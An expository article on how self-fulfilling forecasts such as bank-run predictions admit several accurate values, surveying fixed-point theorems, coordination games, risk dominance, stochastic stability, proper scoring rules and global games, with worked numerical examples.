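# Equilibrium selection among self-fulfilling forecasts: coordination games and learning forecasters

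## How several forecasts of the same event can each come true

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that proves accurate partly because people acted on it. The usual example is a bank run. A bank holds only part of its depositors' money in cash, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If a newspaper forecasts a run, some readers withdraw their savings to be safe, which makes a run more likely. If it forecasts calm, most readers leave their savings alone and the bank probably survives. Either forecast may come true, and the bank's loans and reserves do not determine which one does. Economists, game theorists and, more recently, machine learning researchers have proposed several explanations of what does.

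### The bank-run map

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on the story. In their example a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw, and the true probability of a run, once the figure is out, is

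f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast map f takes the probability that the newspaper announces and returns the probability that results. A forecast is accurate when the two are equal, and a p with f(p) = p is called a fixed point. In the formula, f(p) differs from p only by the product at the end, which is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points.

| Announced p | Resulting f(p) | Difference |
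|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | +0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A newspaper that announces a 30% chance of a run overstates the danger, because its readers then produce a run with probability 24.6%. If it announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run is exactly what it announced. Over many banks like this one, the newspaper's record would look perfect if it had always announced 90%, with runs at nine banks in ten, and just as perfect if it had always announced 10%, with runs at one in ten. King and Mertens's main complaint about such forecasts, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023), is that people normally look for a mistake when a prediction fails, and here no prediction fails.

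A forecast can affect an event even when only one forecast of it would be accurate. King and Mertens discuss credit scoring, where a lender who expects a borrower to default charges more for the loan and so makes default more likely. Suppose the map for some borrower were f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The lender's forecast would affect the outcome a good deal, but only a forecast of 0.4 would be accurate. For a smooth map to have two separate fixed points, its slope must be above 1 somewhere between them, so that a small change in the forecast causes a larger change in the outcome. The bank-run map is that steep around 0.6, where raising the newspaper's forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by about 1.2 points. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a map whose outputs always move less than its inputs, by some fixed proportion, has exactly one fixed point.

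### Merton's parable and the theorem of 1954

The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queues frightened other depositors, and within two days the rumour was true. Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so they took strikebreaking work. Merton added that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from the industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is evidence that the opposite belief, that Black workers would not break strikes, would have been just as accurate had unions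 acted on it.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation". This fits a rumour that a bank is insolvent, because the bank was solvent when the rumour started. It fits the newspaper's forecast less well, because what depositors will do may not be settled until they read it, so the forecast may not be false at the start. For forecasts, it is more useful to drop the requirement of initial falsehood and call a forecast self-fulfilling if it is accurate given its own effect on the outcome, and a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

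Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by astronomers' predictions. The forecast map f is flat for the comet, so there is only one accurate forecast. In a footnote, he also mentioned self-defeating prophecies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service whose prediction that a road will be empty causes it to fill. The map in such cases slopes downwards and, if continuous, also has a single fixed point.

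For much of the twentieth century, scholars worried more that no published forecast could be accurate than that several could. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. A forecaster who tries to allow for the public's reaction must publish a different figure, which provokes a different reaction, and so on without end.

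Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), answered this for market prices, and Herbert Simon answered it the same year for election forecasts that might send voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but when the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, the argument needs only school calculus. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that p is accurate. For the bank, the difference is +0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's version of the proof, in which a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. The argument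 holds even if Morgenstern's corrections never end, since it does not require them to converge.

The argument shows that at least one accurate public forecast exists, but not how many. The pencil line can cross the diagonal once or, as with the bank, three times. If it never touches the diagonal without crossing it, the number of crossings is odd. When there are three crossings, the theorem gives a forecaster no basis for choosing among them.

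It also does not tell the forecaster where the crossings are. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster can calculate a crossing only by knowing the whole map, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that the map changes when the forecaster's reputation does. Palacio-Vera also separates situations by whether the people in them are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, or "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a run. Among trackers, a fully trusted forecaster can make an accurate public forecast even where no accurate private forecast (one that nobody hears) was available. The main obstacle to accuracy is then the forecaster's credibility.

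The theorem also depends on continuity. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the newspaper's forecast is 50% or more, and the chance of a run is 20% with the guarantee and 70% without it. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 70% chance of a run, and any other forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no accurate forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in models of a whole economy under uncertainty. In these models, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

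More recent work has recovered part of what continuity provided. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can learn, from outcomes alone and with a reasonable amount of computation, to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, however irregular the map. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be poor, and in the worst case explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who must commit to one predictive model is worse off. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that its own predictions produced gives the same model back, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that outside favourable conditions a single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to compute.

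### A game with two equilibria

The forecast map summarizes how depositors react but doesn't explain why. Game theory does, and one small game is enough for most purposes. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, take it from earlier work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out, where θ measures how good the underlying project is. In the table, the first entry in each cell is the row player's payoff.

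| | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, investing is better if θ is above 1, and staying out is better if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player wants to do what the other does. This makes the game a coordination game, in which an action has a higher payoff when more of the other players take it.

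A Nash equilibrium is a choice of action for every player such that no player would gain by changing alone. When θ is between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If both players invest, each receives θ, and a player who switched to staying out would get 0. If both stay out, each receives 0, and a player who switched to investing would get θ − 1, which is negative. In a third equilibrium, each player invests with probability 1 − θ, and both are indifferent between the two actions.

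Morris and Shin also describe a version with a very large number of players, which makes the connection with forecasts easiest to see. Investing then pays θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of the others who invest. Suppose someone announces a forecast of that share and everyone believes it. Everyone invests if the forecast is above 1 − θ, and nobody invests if it is below. If θ = 0.4, a forecast that everyone will invest comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. A forecast of exactly 0.6 leaves people indifferent, and could come true only if 60% of them happened to invest. These three forecasts correspond to the three fixed points of the bank-run map, although here the map jumps from 0 to 1. If investors differed a little in their costs or caution, the map would rise more gradually, more like the bank-run map.

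Payoff dominance is one of two standard ways game theorists rank the equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the investment game, it is always the one in which both players invest, because θ is greater than 0.

Risk dominance takes account of what a player loses by guessing wrong about the other. A player who deviates alone loses θ from the equilibrium in which both invest, and 1 − θ from the one in which both stay out. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss from deviating, so investing is risk-dominant when θ exceeds 1/2. Equivalently, investing is risk-dominant when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. That player's expected payoff is θ/2 + (θ − 1)/2 = θ − 1/2 from investing and 0 from staying out.

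The two rankings therefore agree when θ is above 1/2 and conflict when it is below. With θ = 0.3, both players would be better off if both invested, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not expects to lose 0.2 by investing. Bank depositors are in much the same position. Those who want the bank to survive do best if they all leave their money in, but a depositor who stays while the others run may lose most of it.

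### Scoring rules

A forecaster who publishes a probability may also have an interest in the outcome, because the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy. A scoring rule sets that reward as a number that depends on the published probability and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as something to maximise. Many recent authors treat it as a penalty to minimise, which only reverses the signs.

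Write S(p, q) for the average score of a forecaster who announces p when the true probability is q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no announcement beats the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that every other announcement does worse. Two strictly proper rules account for most of the uses:

- The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.
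- The quadratic rule pays −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not.

The quadratic rule is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They also report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its participants by the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic rule also matters for learning forecasters because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

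This example shows how the rules reward honesty. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the forecast has no effect on the weather. The table gives the average score for four announced probabilities p. The last column uses a tempting but improper rule, which gives a score of p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not.

| Announced | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear (not proper) |
|---|---|---|---|
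| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The forecaster scores best on average by announcing the honest figure of 0.7 under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, but by claiming to be certain of rain under the linear rule. Under the quadratic rule, announcing p when the probability of rain is q gives an average score of −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, and makes it zero by announcing q.

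The argument so far holds q fixed while p varies, which is reasonable for the weather. But the probability of a bank run is f(p), so it changes with the newspaper's announcement. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.1 and the chance of a run is then 0.1. Given that chance, 0.1 has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule. The same is true of 0.6 and 0.9 when they are announced, so this test does not distinguish among the three. If the newspaper instead accounts for how each announcement would change the chance of a run, a strictly proper rule no longer guarantees honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring figure is then, in general, not a fixed point.

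### What might decide the outcome

Morris and Shin describe the same gap in economists' accounts of currency crises and bank runs. Each set of beliefs is coherent and proves correct if people hold it, so economists cannot predict which self-fulfilling forecast will come true without explaining where the beliefs came from.

One answer is that players who are unsure what others will do take the risk-dominant action, which is the safer choice if they misjudge each other. In some models of a population whose members occasionally make mistakes, the risk-dominant equilibrium also prevails in the long run. The theory of global games reaches a similar result, because a small private error in each player's observation of θ can eliminate all but one equilibrium. Other economists hold that payoffs often don't determine which equilibrium occurs, and that people coordinate on whatever they can all see,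 such as a headline or the previous outcome. If the forecaster is a learning system that repeatedly refits its forecast to the latest outcomes, the fixed point it reaches depends on where it started. If the forecaster maximizes its score and accounts for its own influence, it will announce whichever figure scores best, even if that figure is inaccurate.

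## Selection by risk: Harsanyi and Selten's criterion and models of rare mistakes

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to give every game a single solution. According to Van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), they wanted the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on its setting or history. If such a theory were correct, anyone who knew the payoffs of a bank's depositors would know which self-fulfilling forecast to publish.

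### The axioms behind risk dominance

Assuming that the other player is equally likely to take either action identifies the risk-dominant equilibrium only in symmetric games. Harsanyi and Selten's rule covers any game with two players, two actions each, and two equilibria in which each player's action is the only best reply. For each equilibrium, the rule multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

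Suppose that θ in the investment game is 0.8 for one player and 0.3 for the other. If both invest, the first player would lose 0.8 by deviating alone and the second would lose 0.3, and the product of these losses is 0.24. If both stay out, the losses are 0.2 and 0.7, and the product is 0.14. Investing has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant, even though the second player would stay out if the first were equally likely to invest or stay out. In this game, investing is risk-dominant exactly when the two values of θ add up to more than 1.

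We can make the same comparison using how confident each player must be that the other will invest. The first player will invest if the second invests with a probability above 0.2, and the second will invest if the first does so with a probability above 0.7. Investing is risk-dominant when these two thresholds add up to less than 1, as they do here.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule from four axioms:

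- In every game, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or the two tie.
- They tie if the game is symmetric and the players have opposite preferences between the equilibria.
- Two games with the same best replies have the same ranking.
- If an equilibrium is ahead or tied, and one player's payoff from it rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it is ahead afterwards.

The proof begins with the third axiom, under which only the two thresholds matter. In a symmetric game with opposite preferences, the thresholds add up to 1. Every pair that adds up to 1 belongs to some game of this kind, so neither equilibrium is ahead for any such pair. Raising a player's payoff from joint investment lowers that player's threshold, so by the fourth axiom investing is ahead whenever the thresholds add up to less than 1. The same argument in reverse shows that staying out is ahead when they add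 up to more than 1.

The third axiom is the one that excludes payoff dominance. Suppose θ is 0.6 for both players, and each also gets a bonus of 1 whenever the other stays out. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so their best replies don't change, and investing is still risk-dominant. But each player now gets 1 if both stay out and 0.6 if both invest, so staying out has become payoff-dominant.

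### Why Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first

Despite these axioms, Harsanyi and Selten's full theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflicted. Van Damme illustrates the conflict with a stag hunt adapted from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both choose a safer option. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other player gets 3. Hunting is payoff-dominant, but a player does better by hunting only if the probability that the other hunts is above two thirds, so the safe option is risk-dominant.

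Harsanyi and Selten chose hunting because they assumed that rational players could rely on each other to act in their common interest. Each player would hunt if they trusted the other to hunt, and both would like that trust to exist. Aumann argued that talking beforehand would not establish it. A player who intends to play safe also wants the other to hunt, because this raises the safe player's payoff from 2 to 3. Both kinds of player would therefore promise to hunt, and the promise would carry no information. In a postscript to their book, Harsanyi and Selten accepted that talk might not help, and that anyone who thinks payoff dominance essential to rationality must assume it from the start.

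Aumann's objection is weaker in the investment game, where a player who stays out gets 0 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by misleading anyone. It applies well to a bank run, because a depositor who plans to withdraw wants the others to leave their money in and so has a reason to tell them the bank is safe.

Harsanyi later changed his mind. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will occur. The most probable equilibrium is the solution. Van Damme notes that this theory doesn't compare equilibria by their payoffs.

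### Counting mistakes

Risk dominance also emerges in models whose players reason very little. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population in which more successful actions spread but some players keep changing their actions at random. Peyton Young published a similar model in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

A simple version, based on the set-up in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996), has ten people. In each period, everyone chooses one action and plays it in the investment game against each of the other nine, with θ = 0.6. Players choose the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, so in effect they use the latest outcome as their forecast. With a small probability ε, a player makes a mistake and does the opposite. Mistakes are independent.

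Investing is the best reply if at least four of the other nine (more than 40%) invested last time. Without mistakes, a group in which nobody or everybody invests stays that way forever.

Four players must invest by mistake in the same period for the group to leave the state in which nobody invests. The other six then see four investors among their nine opponents and invest in the next period. The original four see only three other investors and go back to staying out, but one period later they see six investors and join them. After only three mistakes, everyone would return to staying out. To leave the state in which everyone invests, seven players must stay out by mistake in the same period. If only six do, four investors remain and the group recovers.

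There are 210 ways to choose four players from ten, and 120 ways to choose seven. For small ε, the chance of the first change in any period is therefore about 210ε⁴, and the chance of the second is about 120ε⁷. In the long run, the time that the group spends with everyone investing, divided by the time it spends with nobody investing, is about

210ε⁴ / 120ε⁷ = 1.75/ε³.

If ε is 0.01, the odds are about 1.75 million to one, and halving ε makes them eight times as large. As ε approaches zero, the share of time in which everyone invests approaches 100%, wherever the group started. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not approach zero as ε does.

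The same calculation for other values of θ gives the following numbers.

| θ | Mistakes needed to get from nobody to everyone investing | Mistakes needed to get back | Long-run odds of everyone investing (small ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 0.22ε⁷ |
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 0.57ε³ |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7 | 1.75/ε³ |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 4.5/ε⁷ |

At all four values, the players would be better off if everyone invested. But at 0.2 and 0.4 they spend almost all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, where nobody invests.

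The result depends on the basins of attraction. The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the process ends there if no one makes a mistake. At θ = 0.6, the group ends with everyone investing if it starts with four to ten investors, and with nobody investing if it starts with three or fewer. It takes more mistakes to leave the larger basin.

In Young's model, players see only a sample of others' past actions. His method also handles games with many equilibria. For each equilibrium, one finds the set of transitions that requires the fewest total mistakes to lead there from all the others. The equilibrium with the smallest total is stochastically stable.

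### How long the change takes

These models can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium they select. With ten players, θ = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, a group that starts with nobody investing will wait an average of about half a million periods for four simultaneous mistakes. With 100 players, it needs 40 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is more than 10⁵² periods. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) describes this as a common criticism of the approach, since the time needed to escape the wrong equilibrium grows exponentially with the population when mistakes are rare enough. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) shows that the time needed to come close to equilibrium can grow exponentially even in games with very simple payoffs, if random shocks affect each player separately.

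Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines the outcome in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The outcome can be different if people interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each responds only to the two people beside them. At θ = 0.6, a player now invests if at least one neighbour did. Two adjacent players who invest by mistake in the same period will keep each other investing, and the block of investors will grow by one person on each side every period until it fills the circle. With ε = 0.01, a pair of adjacent mistakes happens somewhere in the circle about once every 100 periods, and everyone is investing about 49 periods later. In a circle where everyone invests, two adjacent players who stop by mistake start again in the next period, since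 each still has a neighbour who invests.

Kreindler and Young explain that this works because many small groups can change at the same time, so a larger population does not slow the process down. They also report Montanari and Saberi's finding that long-distance links slow it down, although such links speed up the spread of a disease. This limits how well Ellison's answer applies to public forecasts. Readers of a newspaper's forecast respond to a figure for the whole bank, so their situation is more like that of the large mixed population, where the starting point matters most.

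Kreindler and Young answer that mistakes need not be so rare. In their model everyone responds to the whole population, and players follow a logit rule, under which a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. They found that the expected wait grows exponentially with the population when noise is below a critical level, but has a limit that does not depend on the population's size when noise is above it. If about 12% of players would switch by mistake when nobody else had switched, the change is fast however small the advantage of the risk-dominant equilibrium. A lower rate is enough if the advantage is larger. For a rate of about 5%, they put the wait at roughly 20 to 50 periods in games where that rate is above the critical level.

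The logit rule gives a curve much like the forecast map, plotting the share investing next against the share investing now. More noise makes the curve less steep. In the investment game with θ = 0.6, the curve loses its two lower fixed points when the mistake rate with nobody investing reaches about 6%, and at the only remaining one about 98% of players invest. The group then moves there without waiting for mistakes to coincide. This explanation differs from stochastic stability because so much noise leaves only one accurate forecast, with no others to select from. Kreindler and Young add that lasting differences in people's tastes would have the same effect as mistakes.

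### When mistakes are rarer in some states than in others

Counting mistakes makes sense if all mistakes are about equally likely. Bergin and Lipman questioned this assumption. Economists usually interpret the mistakes as experiments, and people who are doing well have less reason to experiment.

In the ten-player example with θ = 0.4, it takes seven mistakes to leave the state in which nobody invests and four to leave the state in which everyone does. At ε = 0.01, the long-run odds are about 1.75 million to one in favour of nobody investing. Now suppose players are more careful when things are going well, so the mistake rate falls from ε to ε² whenever at least seven people invest. The four mistakes needed to leave full investment now have a probability of about 210ε⁸, while the seven needed to leave the other state still have a probability of about 120ε⁷. The odds become about 57 to one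 in favour of everyone investing. More generally, if the lower rate is ε to the power α, the prediction reverses when 4α is greater than 7.

Bergin and Lipman proved that small mistake rates, if they can vary from state to state, can bring the process as close as one likes to any long-run outcome it could have without mistakes. Any strict equilibrium (one in which each player has a unique best reply) can therefore be selected. They concluded that rare mistakes narrow down the possible outcomes only through the modeller's assumptions about mistake rates.

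They also found that the same equilibria are stochastically stable as in the original result if the mistake rates in different states stay in fixed proportion as they shrink. But this condition concerns only the limit. When ε is 0.01, ε² and ε/100 are both 0.0001, so nobody could tell from observing such a group which formula its mistakes followed.

A better reply is to specify what makes mistakes likely. Kreindler and Young note that the logit rule also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, although its mistake rates vary with the state. In the ten-player game, suppose that one player at a time reconsiders. If k others are investing, a player who switches to investing changes their own payoff per opponent by θ − 1 + k/9. These changes add up to 10θ − 5 as the group goes from nobody investing to everyone investing. The long-run odds of everyone investing rather than nobody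 are e raised to the power β(10θ − 5), where β measures how strongly players avoid mistakes that lower their payoff. The odds favour investing when θ is above 1/2, which is also when investing is risk-dominant.

Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it. In Bergin and Lipman's example, it depends on how satisfied the players are. In the game with the bonus, players are much better off when nobody invests, but the bonus doesn't change how much they lose by any mistake. Economists who expect satisfied people to experiment less therefore have reason to doubt the result, even if they accept that people avoid mistakes that would greatly reduce their payoffs.

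Which equilibrium is selected also depends on the rule players follow when they are not making mistakes. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the payoff-dominant equilibrium can be selected if players copy whoever earned the most. When players are paired at random, two people who invest by mistake may meet and earn more than anyone else, and the rest then copy them.

Players can also settle on the risk-dominant action when they look ahead rather than respond only to the last period. Krzysztof Burdzy, David Frankel and Ady Pauzner showed this in 2001 with a model that Muhamet Yildiz (2024) summarises in the lecture notes *Global Games*. In their version of the investment game, θ drifts up and down at random, and players get a chance to change their action only now and then. If the drift is slow and the chances are frequent, there is a unique solution, in which players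 take whichever action is currently risk-dominant.

### More than two actions or players

Adding a third action can change the selected equilibrium even if that action is strictly dominated, meaning it is always worse than some other action. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, reports Kim and Wong's argument that the population models are not robust to such additions.

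The ten-player game with θ = 0.6 shows why once players have a third option, sabotage. A saboteur always gets −10, which is worse than staying out, and an investor who meets a saboteur gets −9. If one player sabotages by mistake while the rest invest, each investor's average payoff falls to about −0.47, so their best reply is to stay out. Within two more periods nobody is investing. One mistake is now enough to leave full investment, but it still takes four to return, so the stochastically stable state is the one in which nobody invests. Comparing only investing and staying out would select full investment instead.

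A stronger condition avoids this problem. An equilibrium is ½-dominant if each player's action is the best reply whenever the player thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the others will play their part, whatever they might do otherwise. If a game has a ½-dominant equilibrium, the models with equally likely mistakes select it. Many games, including the one with sabotage, have no such equilibrium. In that game, investing is not the best reply if half the others might be saboteurs, and staying out is not the best reply if half might invest.

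Harsanyi and Selten's own criterion also has difficulties in larger games. Van Damme points out that risk dominance need not be transitive when there are more than two actions. Equilibrium A may risk-dominate B, and B may risk-dominate C, without A risk-dominating C. Harsanyi's 1995 theory avoids pairwise comparisons by assessing all equilibria together.

With more than two players, different ways of measuring risk can give different answers. In a stag hunt with n players, each hunter gets 1 if everyone hunts and 0 otherwise, while a player who chooses the safe option gets x for certain, with x between 0 and 1. Harsanyi and Selten assume that each player expects the others either all to hunt or all to play safe, and hunts if the probability z they assign to the others all hunting is above x. The other players don't know this player's z and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely,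 so they expect the player to hunt with probability 1 − x. Each player therefore puts the chance that all n − 1 others will hunt at (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and hunting is risk-dominant if this is greater than x. Hans Carlsson and van Damme studied the same game with slightly uncertain payoffs and found that players should hunt only if x is below 1/n. With ten players and x = 0.15, Harsanyi and Selten's calculation favours hunting, since 0.85⁹ is about 0.23, but Carlsson and van Damme's favours the safe option, since 0.15 is more than 1/10.

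Van Damme ends with a result by Henk Norde and colleagues that applies to every theory of this kind. Suppose that some players commit to their part of a game's solution. It seems reasonable to require that the remaining players' parts still solve the smaller game they face. Norde and colleagues proved that if a theory meets this requirement, gives every game at least one solution, and has the player in any one-player game choose an action with the highest payoff, then its solutions must include every Nash equilibrium. A theory that always selects a single equilibrium must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

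## Selection by private noise: global games

Harsanyi and Selten assumed that every player knows every payoff exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) instead studied what they called global games, in which the payoffs are drawn at random and each player observes them with a small private error. For games with two players and two actions, they proved that as the errors shrink, players who keep ruling out choices that cannot be best must end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their proof does not rely on selection axioms or random mistakes by players.

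### How certainty spreads inward from the extremes

In the investment game, investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. Suppose each player sees a signal x equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, the players regard every value of θ as equally likely. A player who sees x therefore expects both θ and the other player's signal to be x on average. The other player's signal has a standard deviation of σ√2 around x, because the gap between the signals is the difference between two independent errors.

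Let σ be 0.1. Staying out is dominant (better whatever the other player does) at any signal below 0, and investing is dominant at any signal above 1. Economists call these two ranges the dominance regions.

For a player whose signal is 0.1, investing would be worth 0.1 if the other player were certain to invest. But the other player stays out at any signal below 0, and the probability of such a signal is Φ(−0.1/0.141), or about 24%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Investing is therefore worth at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the player stays out. The same reasoning applies to every signal up to 0.148.

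Both players can work this out, so each knows that the other will stay out at any signal below 0.148, and not only below 0. This rules out investing at somewhat higher signals, which rules it out at higher signals still. In general, if the other player invests only above some cutoff k, investing at signal x is worth x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)). The best reply is to invest above the cutoff b(k), which is the value of x that solves

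x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

Applying b repeatedly to 0 gives the signals below which players must stay out, and applying it repeatedly to 1 gives the signals above which they must invest.

| Times b is applied (σ = 0.1) | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

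Both columns converge to 1/2. A player whose signal is exactly at the other's cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so b(k) = k only if k = 1/2. This is true for every σ, so the size of the errors affects only how many steps the players need. Both cutoffs are within 0.01 of 1/2 after 13 steps when σ = 0.1, but getting that close takes more than 100 steps when σ = 0.01.

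The one strategy that survives is to invest when x is above 1/2, and investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2. For a given θ, each player invests with probability Φ((θ − 1/2)/σ). If θ is 0.6, this is 84% when σ is 0.1 and almost 100% when σ is 0.01. (The working-paper version of Morris and Shin's survey of global games prints the formula with its sign reversed, which would make players less likely to invest in better projects.)

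### Why tiny errors matter

Suppose σ is 0.01 and both players see a signal of 0.4. Both can be practically sure that θ is between 0.35 and 0.45, where neither action is dominant and both would gain if both invested. Yet they stay out, because of what players would do at signals far from their own. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes this as the "remote influence" of the dominance regions on play at the signals between them. A hunter may abandon the stag because another hunter may think that a third may think, and so on, that hares are too plentiful for the stag to be worth hunting.

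Morris and Shin give a way to count the levels of the players' shared certainty. When both see 0.4, each is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2. Each is also at least 99% sure that both are 99% sure of this. With σ = 0.01, their formula shows that such statements hold for six levels and fail at the seventh. Smaller errors add more levels, but the number is always finite, even if 99% is replaced by any other probability above 50%. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, the statements would hold at every level with complete certainty, and both players could rationally invest.

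The players would all be better off if they all invested whenever θ is above 0, but they invest only above 1/2. Morris and Shin note that talking could help, since the players could truthfully announce their signals and invest whenever the combined estimate of θ was positive. As in Aumann's argument about the stag hunt, this fails if each player benefits from the other's investment even when staying out, because each then has a reason to exaggerate their signal.

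### The rule for a crowd

The calculation barely changes when there are very many players and the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of others who invest. A player's expected value of l equals the probability that any given opponent invests, so b and the cutoff of 1/2 stay the same. For a given θ, the share who invest is now certain to be Φ((θ − 1/2)/σ), which is 84% at θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1.

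Morris and Shin point out that a player can find the right action without following the chain of eliminations. The player only needs to estimate θ from the signal, treat every value of l between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and take the better action. The average value of l is then 1/2, so the player estimates that investing is worth x − 1/2. They call this action Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely.

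The rule works because players learn something about θ from their signals but nothing about how their signals rank among everyone else's. Oyama (2023) gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Global Games I*. Suppose everyone invests if their signal is above the same cutoff, and one player's signal falls exactly on it. The others who invest are those whose errors are larger than this player's. Since all the errors are drawn from the same distribution, this player's error is as likely to be in the top tenth as in any other tenth. The share of others who invest is therefore equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not the errors are normal.

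This belief is correct only at the cutoff. A player who sees 0.6 when σ is 0.01 should be almost certain that nearly everyone will invest. The Laplacian rule still gives this player the right action, because investing is even more attractive than the rule implies. But the rule would be a poor way to forecast how many players will invest.

For other games with two actions and identical players, let π(l, θ) be the gain from acting rather than not acting when a share l of the others act. The threshold θ* is the value of θ at which the average of π(l, θ) over all l from 0 to 1 is zero. This extends the risk-dominance test for symmetric two-player games.

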